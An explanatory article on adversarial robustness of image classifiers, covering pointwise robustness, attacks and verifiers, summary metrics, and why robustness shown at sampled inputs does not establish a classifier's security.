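# Why adversarial robustness measured at one test input does not show that a classifier is secure

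## What it means for a classifier to be robust at one input

A classifier is a function, f, that gives each input one label from a fixed set. A digit reader takes a picture of a handwritten digit and returns a number from 0 to 9; a spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the function from examples and can be very accurate on ordinary inputs. Adversarial robustness is a separate property, the extent to which the label stays the same under small changes to the input that are chosen to do harm. Engineers check this one input at a time, and it is easy to mistake the result for a fact about the whole classifier.

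Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date the first publication on fooling classifiers with altered inputs to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues changed the text of emails to get past linear spam filters. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues showed that neural networks have the same weakness. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

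The usual example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers raised or lowered the image's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

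The gradient gave the direction of each move, since it shows for every pixel whether raising it would increase the classifier's error. Such small changes work because they add up across many pixels. In the simplest case, a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. Moving each pixel by r in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by r·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of pixels although no pixel moves further than r. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so adversarial examples seldom occur by chance and someone has to search for them.

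### Distance, and the ball around an input

"Small" needs a distance. Two are common, and both treat an image as a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ:

- L2, the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²)
- L-infinity (L∞), the largest change to any one number: ‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The L∞ and L2 distances can rank the same two changes in opposite order. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the distance and the pixel scale are stated. Some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second.

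The ball of radius r around x is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. Many papers use ε for the radius. Under L∞ distance, the ball is a cube, because each pixel's value can change by up to r independently of the others.

### Pointwise robustness

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave the definition that the rest of the subject builds on. A classifier f is robust at x with radius r if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball of radius r around x. The pointwise robustness of f at x is the radius at which this first fails:

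ρ(f, x) = inf { r ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x with radius r }

ρ is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. The formula uses "inf" because inputs with another label may come arbitrarily close to some distance without reaching it. Bastani and colleagues use L∞, but the formula works with any distance. They count an input as fragile at radius r if it has an adversarial example within r or if ρ = r.

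The formula compares f(x′) with f(x), the classifier's own label at x, and does not use the true label. A classifier that labels a panda image "gibbon" is therefore robust at that image if it also labels every other image in the ball "gibbon". A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has infinite ρ at every input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, distinguishes a stable prediction from a correct one and points out that proving correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which nobody has.

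Some papers define adversarial examples differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines one as a nearby input to which the classifier assigns a label other than the true label of x. The two definitions agree unless the classifier mislabels x. In that case, x is its own adversarial example at distance zero under this definition, while ρ may be large under the earlier one. Readers comparing figures from two papers should therefore first check which definition each paper uses.

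### Attacks and verifiers

Nobody can find ρ by testing every neighbour of an input, because a single MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ of them (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*). There are two practical approaches. One can overestimate ρ, and the other can underestimate it.

An attack searches the ball for an input with a different label. The standard kind starts near x, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 such steps per input. If the attack finds an input with a different label at distance d from x, that input proves that ρ is at most d. The search may have missed a nearer one, so d can overestimate ρ but not underestimate it. A failed search proves nothing about ρ, because it may have missed an adversarial example inside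 the ball.

A verifier takes f, x and r and tries to prove that no input in the ball has a different label, for example by bounding how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input moves. A successful proof, called a certificate, shows that ρ is at least r. The verifier may also return "unknown". A complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust, but for common neural networks that problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Brau and colleagues report that most current verifiers therefore solve an easier, approximate problem and can fail to certify a classifier that is robust. The radius they certify is at most ρ.

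Suppose an attack on an image finds a different label at L∞ distance 0.031, and a verifier proves that the label stays the same up to distance 0.012. Then ρ, the distance to the nearest input with a different label, lies between 0.012 and 0.031. The classifier is robust at this image for a radius of 0.01 and not robust for a radius of 0.04. For a radius of 0.02, these two results don't determine whether it is robust.

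In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much farther away an attack's best adversarial example is than the true nearest one, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten MNIST images and each of the nine wrong labels, they looked for the nearest input that the network gave that label, first with a strong attack and then with a complete verifier that narrowed down the distance by binary search. The verifier finished 38 of the 90 searches under L∞. In those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the proved minimum averaged 0.038. The averages are close, but in many single cases the true nearest example was 30 or 40% closer than the attack's best, because the attack had settled in a local minimum.

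Approximate verifiers did worse in the same period. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared several of them with exact minimum distances for MNIST images, and the best certified L∞ radius was less than half the true one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) tested ten MNIST images on networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances an attack found. On small networks like these, most of the gap between certified radii and attack distances seems to come from weak proofs. We can't safely assume the same of a new classifier, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. A low certified radius is also hard to interpret. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being provably robust are independent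 properties, and a network can be very hard to fool without being provably robust.

A claimed proof of robustness may be wrong even when the mathematics is right, because the code that produces it may contain errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certification programs could issue false certificates, and that an attacker could exploit this. Other published scores look like certificates but are only estimates. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates a lower bound on ρ from a sample of gradients near x. This estimate can exceed ρ, and Serban and colleagues cite later work by Goodfellow in which CLEVER's bound was wrong even in theoretical settings.

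### Summary figures over many inputs

Values of ρ at single inputs feed into a few summary figures. Two come from Bastani and colleagues. Let D be the input distribution, the probability distribution from which the inputs met in use are assumed to come. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input drawn from D is fragile at radius r:

q = Pr over x from D of [ ρ(f, x) ≤ r ]

The adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest different label among the fragile inputs only:

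μ(f, r) = E over x from D of [ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ r ]

A lower severity μ is worse, despite its name. In practice, one estimates the frequency and the severity from a test set. If five test inputs have ρ equal to 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, and r is 0.03, the first two are fragile. The estimated frequency is then 40%, and the estimated severity is the average of 0.01 and 0.02, or 0.015.

In practice, estimates use the distance an attack finds in place of ρ. That distance is never smaller than ρ, so the estimates count some fragile inputs as robust and make the frequency too low. Severity can be too high or too low, because the attack overstates some distances and leaves other inputs out of the average. Bastani and colleagues compared three attacks on LeNet, a small digit classifier with 99.08% accuracy, using the same 10,000 test images and a radius of 20 on the 0–255 scale. The one-step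 gradient method behind the panda image found one adversarial example. An older optimisation attack by Szegedy's group gave a frequency of 1.32%. Bastani and colleagues' own attack, which searches the region around x where the network behaves linearly, gave 7.15%. The true share of fragile images in that test set is therefore at least 7.15%.

They then retrained LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from the older attack. The frequency fell by a quarter when measured with that attack, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the stronger one. The network had learned to resist little beyond the attack that produced its training examples.

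The figures that papers now report most often also depend on the true label. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example within r. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no such example exists. Names vary between papers. Mu and Lim call the attack-based figure adversarial accuracy, while Brau and colleagues use "robust accuracy" only for the ideal figure that a perfect verifier would give. On any one test set, that ideal figure is at least as high as the certified accuracy and no higher than the attack-based figure.

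Say a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of the 900, and a verifier certifies 450. Robust accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 45%. The attack fails on another 150 images that the verifier doesn't certify, so their robustness is undecided. Adversarial frequency ignores whether labels are right, so subtracting it from one gives neither figure. A classifier that always answers "cat" has an adversarial frequency of zero, but its robust accuracy is the share of cats in the test set.

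### The number belongs to x

All of these figures rest on checks at particular inputs, but a classifier in use meets other inputs. A verifier proves a statement only about the values of f inside one ball, so two classifiers that agree inside that ball earn the same certificate there, however much they differ outside it. More precise measurement does not remove this limit. Carlini and colleagues measured some of their distances almost exactly, and they still say that the results hold only for the networks and inputs they tested. Network designers are seldom interested in one ball, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes. The balls they do care about have no formal description, so test images stand in for them. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, concludes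 that pointwise robustness does little to build confidence in a system, because nobody can predict all its future inputs. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call such guarantees valuable but partial, since they can miss unsafe behaviour in unexplored regions. Their remedy is global robustness, a strictly stronger property that covers a whole region of inputs.

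A result at x gives a false sense of security if it is read as a result about the whole classifier. Athalye and colleagues use that phrase for a different failure, in which a defence defeats weak attacks only by depriving them of useful gradients. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on this, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The robustness reported for these defences was wrong even for the inputs tested, and a stronger attack could correct it. But no attack at x, however strong, measures ρ at any other input.

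## Which inputs a robustness claim covers

The statement "this classifier is robust at radius 0.01" is incomplete because it leaves out the inputs at which the classifier is robust. It can mean any of four claims of very different strength, and readers need to know which one the writer is making before they can judge it.

### Four claims

- The one-input claim: f is robust at this x. For every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).
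- The test-set claim: f is robust at each of n listed inputs. For every i from 1 to n and every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(xᵢ).
- The distribution claim: f is robust at all but a share q of the inputs drawn from D. Pr over x from D of [ ρ(f, x) ≤ r ] ≤ q.
- The global claim: f is robust at every input in a stated region. For every x in the region and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

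Even the one-input claim contains the words "for every x′", and a proof of it can cover infinitely many inputs, but all of them are neighbours of a single x. The claims differ in which centres x they cover.

The terms "global" and "point-wise" don't reliably show which inputs a robustness claim covers. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of "global robustness". Some papers use the term for robustness at every input, and others for a statistical profile of ρ over a set of test inputs. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert call a measure "point-wise" if it uses one radius, even when it averages over many inputs. It is safer to check how a claim quantifies over x than to rely on these terms.

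Most published results, including certified accuracies, are claims about a test set. The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, also uses a list of inputs, which its organisers sample at random from existing datasets, according to *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023). Other evaluators typically choose inputs ad hoc because they have no principle for selecting them, according to *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019).

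### Which claims imply which

The global claim implies all the others for inputs in its region. If f is robust everywhere in the region, it is robust at every input on any list from that region, and q is zero for any distribution confined to the region. The test-set claim implies the one-input claim for each input in the test set.

The distribution claim implies the weaker claims only with some probability. If q is 1%, one input drawn from D has a 99% chance of being robust, and 100 independent draws are all robust with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The distribution claim guarantees nothing about an input chosen in advance unless D produces that exact input with a probability above q.

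None of these implications holds in reverse. Even q = 0 does not imply the global claim. Suppose that D produces only numbers from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, and that f changes its label at 0.5. At r = 0.05 no input from D is fragile, but the input 0.5 is. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version. If inputs of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both correct and robust at radius r on all of them. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. An input that moves by less than r stays within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so it keeps its label. The label changes only in the gaps between classes, where D produces no inputs. The global claim covers those gaps too, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that over a continuous input space no classifier with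 more than one label can satisfy it.

### Robust at one input, fragile at most others

The most common mistake is to infer too much from the one-input claim, and a small example shows how large the error can be. Let D be the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the true label be A below 0.5 and B above it. The classifier f returns the true label everywhere except on 42 slivers, which are intervals of width 0.000001 where it returns the wrong one. The slivers are at every multiple of 0.02 from 0 to 0.10 (6 slivers) and from 0.30 to 1 (36 slivers).

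Someone tests f at x = 0.2. The nearest slivers are at 0.10 and 0.30, so ρ(f, 0.2) is about 0.1, ten times the radius of 0.01 that the tester cares about. Accuracy is also high, at about 99.996%, because the slivers take up only 42 × 0.000001 = 0.000042 of the range. A test set of 1,000 random inputs has a 96% chance of missing every sliver and showing no errors.

At r = 0.01, though, most inputs are fragile. Neighbouring slivers are 0.02 apart, so every input between two of them lies within 0.01 of one. This makes everything from 0 to 0.10 and from 0.30 to 1 fragile. The slivers at 0.10 and 0.30 extend these ranges to 0.11 and 0.29, so only the inputs between those two points, 18% of the total, are robust. Random noise would rarely reveal this, because a random shift of up to 0.01 from a fragile input lands in a sliver about once in 20,000 tries.

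If we remove every sliver except the two at 0.10 and 0.30, the label throughout the ball around x = 0.2 stays the same, ρ stays the same, and a verifier would issue the same certificate. But now only inputs within 0.01 of 0.10, 0.30 or the true boundary at 0.5 are fragile, so 94% of inputs are robust. An exact measurement of ρ at 0.2 therefore cannot distinguish a classifier that is robust at 94% of inputs from one that is robust at 18%.

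Testing more inputs helps only if the tester chooses them well. The nine inputs 0.12, 0.14, …, 0.28 all pass at r = 0.01 with either classifier. Ten inputs drawn at random from D would all pass with the 42-sliver classifier only about once in 28 million attempts. A random sample therefore supports conclusions that a hand-picked list of the same length does not, and a larger sample supports stronger conclusions.

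### Confidence at a point

Nobody would train the sliver classifier, but networks trained in the ordinary way often do worse. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 83.46% of the test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.00% under an attack with an L∞ radius of 8/255. On MNIST, an ordinary network scored 99.36% without an attack and 0.29% under an attack with a radius of 0.3.

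Asante and colleagues proved that a classifier's high confidence in a correct answer does not guarantee that the answer is robust. Their theorem concerns three quantities at an input x. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The loss is the error measure that training reduces, and it is near zero when the classifier gives the correct label a probability near 1. The local Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which the scores change anywhere in a small ball around x. For any three positive numbers, some classifier has a margin above the first, a loss below the second and a local Lipschitz constant above the third, all at the same point.

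The proof constructs a classifier with two labels. At a distance t from x in one chosen direction, the correct label's score is A − k·t and the other label's score is always 0. At x, the margin is A and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−A)), so neither depends on the steepness k. The predicted label changes once t passes A/k. If A = 10, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.995% at x, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.01 when k = 1,000 and 0.00001 when k = 1,000,000.

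The theorem is about how fast scores change, not about labels. A steep score is harmless if the margin is large enough, since ρ in this construction is A/k, which grows with A. But A and k can take any positive values, so the construction can also put the label change arbitrarily close to a confident input. Confidence at x therefore does not establish even the one-input claim.

An existence proof doesn't show how often confidence misleads in practice, but Asante and colleagues have some indirect evidence. To save computing time, they trained networks on adversarial examples for only 20% of the images in each batch and compared ways of picking those images. On CIFAR-10, picking by margin gave a robust accuracy of 31.92%, no better than the 31.95% from picking at random. Picking the images whose scores changed most under harmless edits, such as flips and crops, gave 38.49%. On CIFAR-100, a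 similar collection with 100 classes, picking by margin beat random choice by 2.6 percentage points, but picking by how scores changed under edits did better than either.

### Robust at every training input, fragile at new ones

A long list of robust inputs can also be misleading, as a construction in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows. Every input has large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature of size δ whose sign is always the true label. The large features also determine the label, but only through a lookup table with random entries, so knowing some entries does not help predict the rest.

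A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always correct on unchanged inputs, but a change slightly larger than δ can make it wrong on any of them. Using the whole table instead would make it both correct and robust, because a small change cannot turn a large feature from +1 into −1. A learner, however, gets only the table entries that appear in its training data. With 1,000 training inputs, the construction uses 16 large features, so the table has 65,536 entries and the training data covers at most 1.5% of them. Prach and Lampert prove that, for a training set of any size, there are problems like this on which every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, barely better than guessing.

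The test-set claim can fail badly in this setting. Suppose a classifier uses the table for the entries it was trained on and the tiny feature for everything else. It labels every input correctly and is robust at all 1,000 of its training inputs, but it is fragile at 98.5% or more of the inputs it will receive.

Trained networks show a milder form of this. Prach and Lampert trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes through the data, using a design that yields a certificate for each image. Its certified accuracy on the training images was almost perfect, even at an L2 radius of 1, about seven times the radius that papers on such networks usually test. On new images from the same collection, it was much lower at every radius. The proofs for the training images were sound, but those images were a biased sample because training had fitted the network to them. Test images not used in training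 don't have this particular bias.

### Robust at every tested input, but not everywhere

The smallest example of the step from tested inputs to all inputs comes from Izza and Marques-Silva. They gave a standard machine-learning library five training points with a single feature. The inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 had label 0, and the inputs 0.7 and 1 had label 1. The library learned to return label 1 whenever

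0.93198992·x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0,

which puts the threshold at x ≈ 0.6946. All five training points get the right label. The closest one to the threshold is 0.7, at a distance of 0.0054, so an evaluation on the training points declares the classifier robust for any r below 0.0054. At the threshold itself there is no robustness at all, because any step down, however small, changes the label.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, and that competition results reporting robust networks must be incorrect. This overstates their case, because a proof that the label holds within 0.005 of 0.7 remains true whatever happens at 0.6946. It becomes an error only when someone reads it as the global claim. The distribution claim is also fairly strong here. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, then at r = 0.005 only those within 0.005 of the threshold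 are fragile, so q is 1%. Their reply to this kind of defence is that people infer D from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that D makes other inputs unlikely but not impossible. That objection is strongest when someone has a reason to look for the unlikely inputs.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measured how much a sample can miss. They placed a black square of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre of images given to an MNIST digit classifier. They asked how far the network's score for 2 must exceed its next-highest score before the square can no longer change its answer to 3. Their verifier, which covers every possible image, found the exact threshold within three hours. Estimates from sampled images were three times too low, so a user who relied on them would have trusted answers that the square could still change. Across all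 their experiments, the bound from sampling a dataset was on average about nine times lower than the verifier's bound. Some of that difference may not matter in practice, because the verifier also counts images that are meaningless noise.

### What one input shows about its neighbours

A result at one input does have consequences for others, if they are close enough. Suppose that ρ(f, x) = R, and let x′ be an input at distance d from x, with d less than R. Then

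ρ(f, x′) ≥ R − d.

Since d is less than R, x′ has the same label as x. By the triangle inequality, any input z less than R − d away from x′ is less than d + (R − d) = R away from x, so z has the same label as x, and therefore as x′.

This bound is the best possible without more information about f, because moving an input straight towards the nearest point with a different label reduces its robustness by exactly the distance moved. Brau and colleagues state the corresponding result for L2 distance, that the gradient of the distance to the decision boundary has length 1 almost everywhere.

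In the sliver example, R is 0.1 at x = 0.2. For a radius of 0.01, the bound covers every input within 0.09 of 0.2, from 0.11 to 0.29. These are all of the robust inputs, 18% of the total, and their robustness follows from one measurement.

The bound establishes robustness at a given radius for other inputs only if R comes from a certificate and exceeds that radius. An attack can only overestimate ρ, so using its result as R could make the bound too large. If a verifier certifies an image at exactly 0.031, the bound guarantees a radius of only 0.011 for an input 0.02 away, and it does not establish robustness at 0.031 for any other input.

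Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet. They excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual test radius | Smallest distance between differently labelled images | Ratio |
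|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The closest pair in each dataset is at least three test radii apart. Risse and colleagues found a larger minimum for CIFAR-10, 0.27, but they used only 10,000 images, and a bigger collection is likely to contain closer pairs. Under L2 distance their minimum was 3.61, compared with a usual test radius of about 0.14. The closest pair in any of their image datasets was two different German traffic signs, 0.07 apart under L∞. *OCCAM* (2024) found only 8 exact duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 ImageNet images and none in CIFAR-10.

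These distances are between images with different labels, and two pictures of cats could be closer to each other than either is to a picture of a dog. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues checked this in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) by finding the nearest other training image of any class for 500 random CIFAR-10 training images. Probably only a very small fraction had a very close neighbour. A ball of the usual size around a photograph therefore contains altered versions of that photograph and hardly ever a different photograph.

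Larger certificates would make little difference. If the classifier labels a cat image and a dog image correctly, its ρ at the cat image cannot exceed the distance between the two, so the most similar pair of differently labeled images in CIFAR-10 limits ρ to 0.212 at both. Testing more images would not cover the input space either. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a ball of L∞ radius 8/255 spans about a sixteenth of each value's range, so covering every possible image would take about 16³⁰⁷² balls, a number with 3,700 digits.

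## How many inputs must be tested before unseen ones can be judged

If 299 CIFAR-10 images drawn at random from D all pass the test, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the images from D are fragile. Testing every possible image is infeasible, but this conclusion doesn't require it because it allows some fragile images and only limits how common they are. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the input space, so the number of tests is the same for emails as for photographs.

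### When every tested input passes

Each draw from D is fragile with probability q, the adversarial frequency, so n independent draws are all robust with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

The tester knows n but not q. If q is large, a run of n passes is unlikely, so such a run is evidence that q is small. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every q that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

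q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Inputs tested, none fragile | Upper bound on q, 95% confidence | Upper bound on q, 99% confidence | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 300% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.50% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

If a classifier passes the test at one random input, that rules out only fragility at more than 95% of inputs. The classifier with 42 slivers, which is fragile at 82% of inputs, passes one random test 18% of the time and two in a row only 3% of the time, so two passes would be enough to rule it out.

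The last column gives a rule of thumb, 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), and the bound is close to 3/n for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%. For a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one, the rule becomes 3.7/n.

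The formula also gives the number of tests needed to show that q is below a given level. It takes 299 tests without a failure to show that q is below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million. Even if all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set passed, q could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a system that handles a million inputs a day would receive 300 fragile ones.

The 95% means that the method sets the bound too low in at most one experiment in twenty. The probability that q is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each value of q was before the experiment. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating such prior beliefs openly, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can disagree. After 100 clean tests, a prior that treats every q as equally likely gives a 95% limit of 2.9%, while the Jeffreys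 prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9%. Prior information about robustness is usually available. Networks trained in the ordinary way are fragile at nearly every input at the usual radii, so if one passes ten attacks in a row, a broken attack is a more likely explanation than a robust network.

### When some inputs fail

If a share p of n tested inputs fails, and neither failures nor passes are rare, the 95% interval is approximately

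p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of 10,000 random inputs. The standard error is 0.0049, so the 95% confidence interval is 40% ± 1 percentage point. If a verifier instead certifies 60 of 100 random inputs, the margin is almost 10 points, and the interval for the certified share runs from roughly 50% to 70%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many inputs.

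These intervals are for the rate the tool measures, which can differ from q. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples and verifiers can fail to certify robust inputs, the first result shows only that q is at least about 39%, and the second only that q is at most about 50%. The same caution applies to the table above, since a hundred certificates put q below 2.95%, but a hundred failed attacks put only that attack's success rate below 2.95%.

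The approximate formula breaks down when failures are rare. If the sample contains none, it gives a margin of zero, however small the sample. The exact method gives an upper bound on q, the largest value at which a sample with this few failures or fewer would still occur 5% of the time. With one fragile input among 100 tested, the bound is 4.7%, compared with 2.95% with none.

The average certified radius also varies from sample to sample. In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) drew 100 random sets at each of three sizes (10, 50 and 100 images) and computed the average certified L∞ radius of each set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of those averages for four of the networks.

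| Network | Sets of 10 | Sets of 50 | Sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.02559 ± 0.00165 | 0.02581 ± 0.00076 | 0.02579 ± 0.00054 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00998 ± 0.00051 | 0.00994 ± 0.00021 | 0.00997 ± 0.00014 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00224 ± 0.00020 | 0.00222 ± 0.00009 | 0.00222 ± 0.00005 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00176 ± 0.00018 | 0.00174 ± 0.00007 | 0.00174 ± 0.00003 |

Going from 10 images to 100 should, in theory, cut the spread by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2. The measured spread fell by a factor of three to four for the first three networks and about six for the last, whose rounded figures are too small to give an exact ratio. With 10 images, the spread was 5 to 10% of the average. Weng and colleagues used only 10 images for their main results. For the three-layer MNIST network, those images gave 0.0240, which is 7% below the average for sets of 100.

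However, a stable average is weak evidence about q. An average radius of 0.0258 could come from images that all have about that radius, or from a mixture in which half have a radius of 0.05 and half have 0.0016. At r = 0.01, no images would be fragile in the first case, but up to half could be in the second.

### Why verified samples are small

Unlike attacks, complete verifiers are often too slow to run on a whole test set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* reports timings for MIPVerify, a complete verifier that handles inputs one by one. On small networks of 500 to 7,144 neurons, MIPVerify took between 2 and 36 hours to check 100 inputs on a 128-core server. For one MNIST network, the first 100 test images took 32 hours, and at that rate the full test set of 10,000 would take 133 days.

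The paper, from August 2025, introduces a verifier called BaVerLy that checks similar inputs together. It analyses each ball separately through the first part of the network, then groups a few inputs of the same class that activate similar neurons. From a middle layer onwards, it tries to prove for the whole group at once that no label can change. If the proof succeeds, every input in the group is certified. If it fails, the solver identifies one suspect ball, and BaVerLy checks that ball alone and continues with the rest. Groups had at most four or eight inputs in the main experiments, and BaVerLy learned during the run which sizes were fastest.

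On sets of 100 inputs from one class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify on average and 4.1 times as fast at best. It needed 12 hours on the MNIST network that had taken 32. If that speed held, it could check about 267 inputs in 32 hours. That would lower the bound after a clean run from 2.95% to 1.1% and narrow the margin around a 60% result from about 10 points to 6. The speedup might be greater on larger sets, because similar inputs are easier to find in them.

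Grouping inputs changes how long each certificate takes to compute but not what it means, because both verifiers are complete and so reach the same answers. The binomial bounds still apply as long as the tester draws the inputs at random before BaVerLy groups them. If the tester chose similar inputs to save time, the sample would no longer be random and the bounds would not apply.

Incomplete verifiers also save time, but they can fail to prove that a robust input is robust. One MNIST network classified 88 of the first 100 test images correctly. BaVerLy proved 69 of those 88 robust, while DeepZ, which is faster, proved only 56. Testing more images would make DeepZ's estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

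Samples of 100 images also give weak evidence for comparing networks, which is a common reason for verifying them. Two MNIST networks in the same experiments had certified accuracies of 84% and 80% on the same 100 images. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if the results differed on only four images, all of which passed on the first network. Even then, if the two networks were equally robust, all four would pass on the same network one time in eight.

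### When the sample misleads

The bounds hold only if the inputs are independent draws from D, the tester fixes them before seeing any results, and nobody has used them to train or tune the classifier. The tester must also fix the radius in advance, because a guarantee for all radii at once needs a wider margin. Even when q is low overall, it can be high within a single class.

The inputs a classifier receives in use may come from a different distribution than the test set. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested robustly trained networks on data unlike their training data. For CIFAR-10, they used four other collections of images with the same classes, and 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and blur. Robust accuracy under L∞ attacks fell by 18 points on average. The best network on the original test set fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, a drop about 30 times the sampling margin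 of 0.9 points for 70.7% on 10,000 images. The original test set was still useful for ranking, since networks that did better on it generally did better on the new images. There were exceptions, including a training method whose network lost 46 points under one type of noise, compared with 9 for the average network.

Draws can also come from D without being independent. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 video frames, 100 from each of 100 clips, and finds none fragile. If all frames in a clip always pass or fail together, the tester has made only 100 independent draws, and the bound is 2.95% instead of 0.03%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between frames of the same clip makes the 10,000 frames equivalent to about 920 independent ones for estimating the share that are fragile.

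Choosing which inputs to report after seeing the results is just as harmful. If 3% of inputs are fragile, a random batch of 100 has a 4.8% chance of containing none. A tester who draws 20 batches has a 62% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and reporting only that batch would support a false upper bound on the fragile share. Leaving out inputs that a verifier couldn't resolve is a less obvious form of selection. Suppose a verifier certifies 60 inputs, finds 10 fragile and runs out of time on 30. Dropping the 30 raises the certified share from 60% to 86%, and the dropped inputs are probably the hardest ones.

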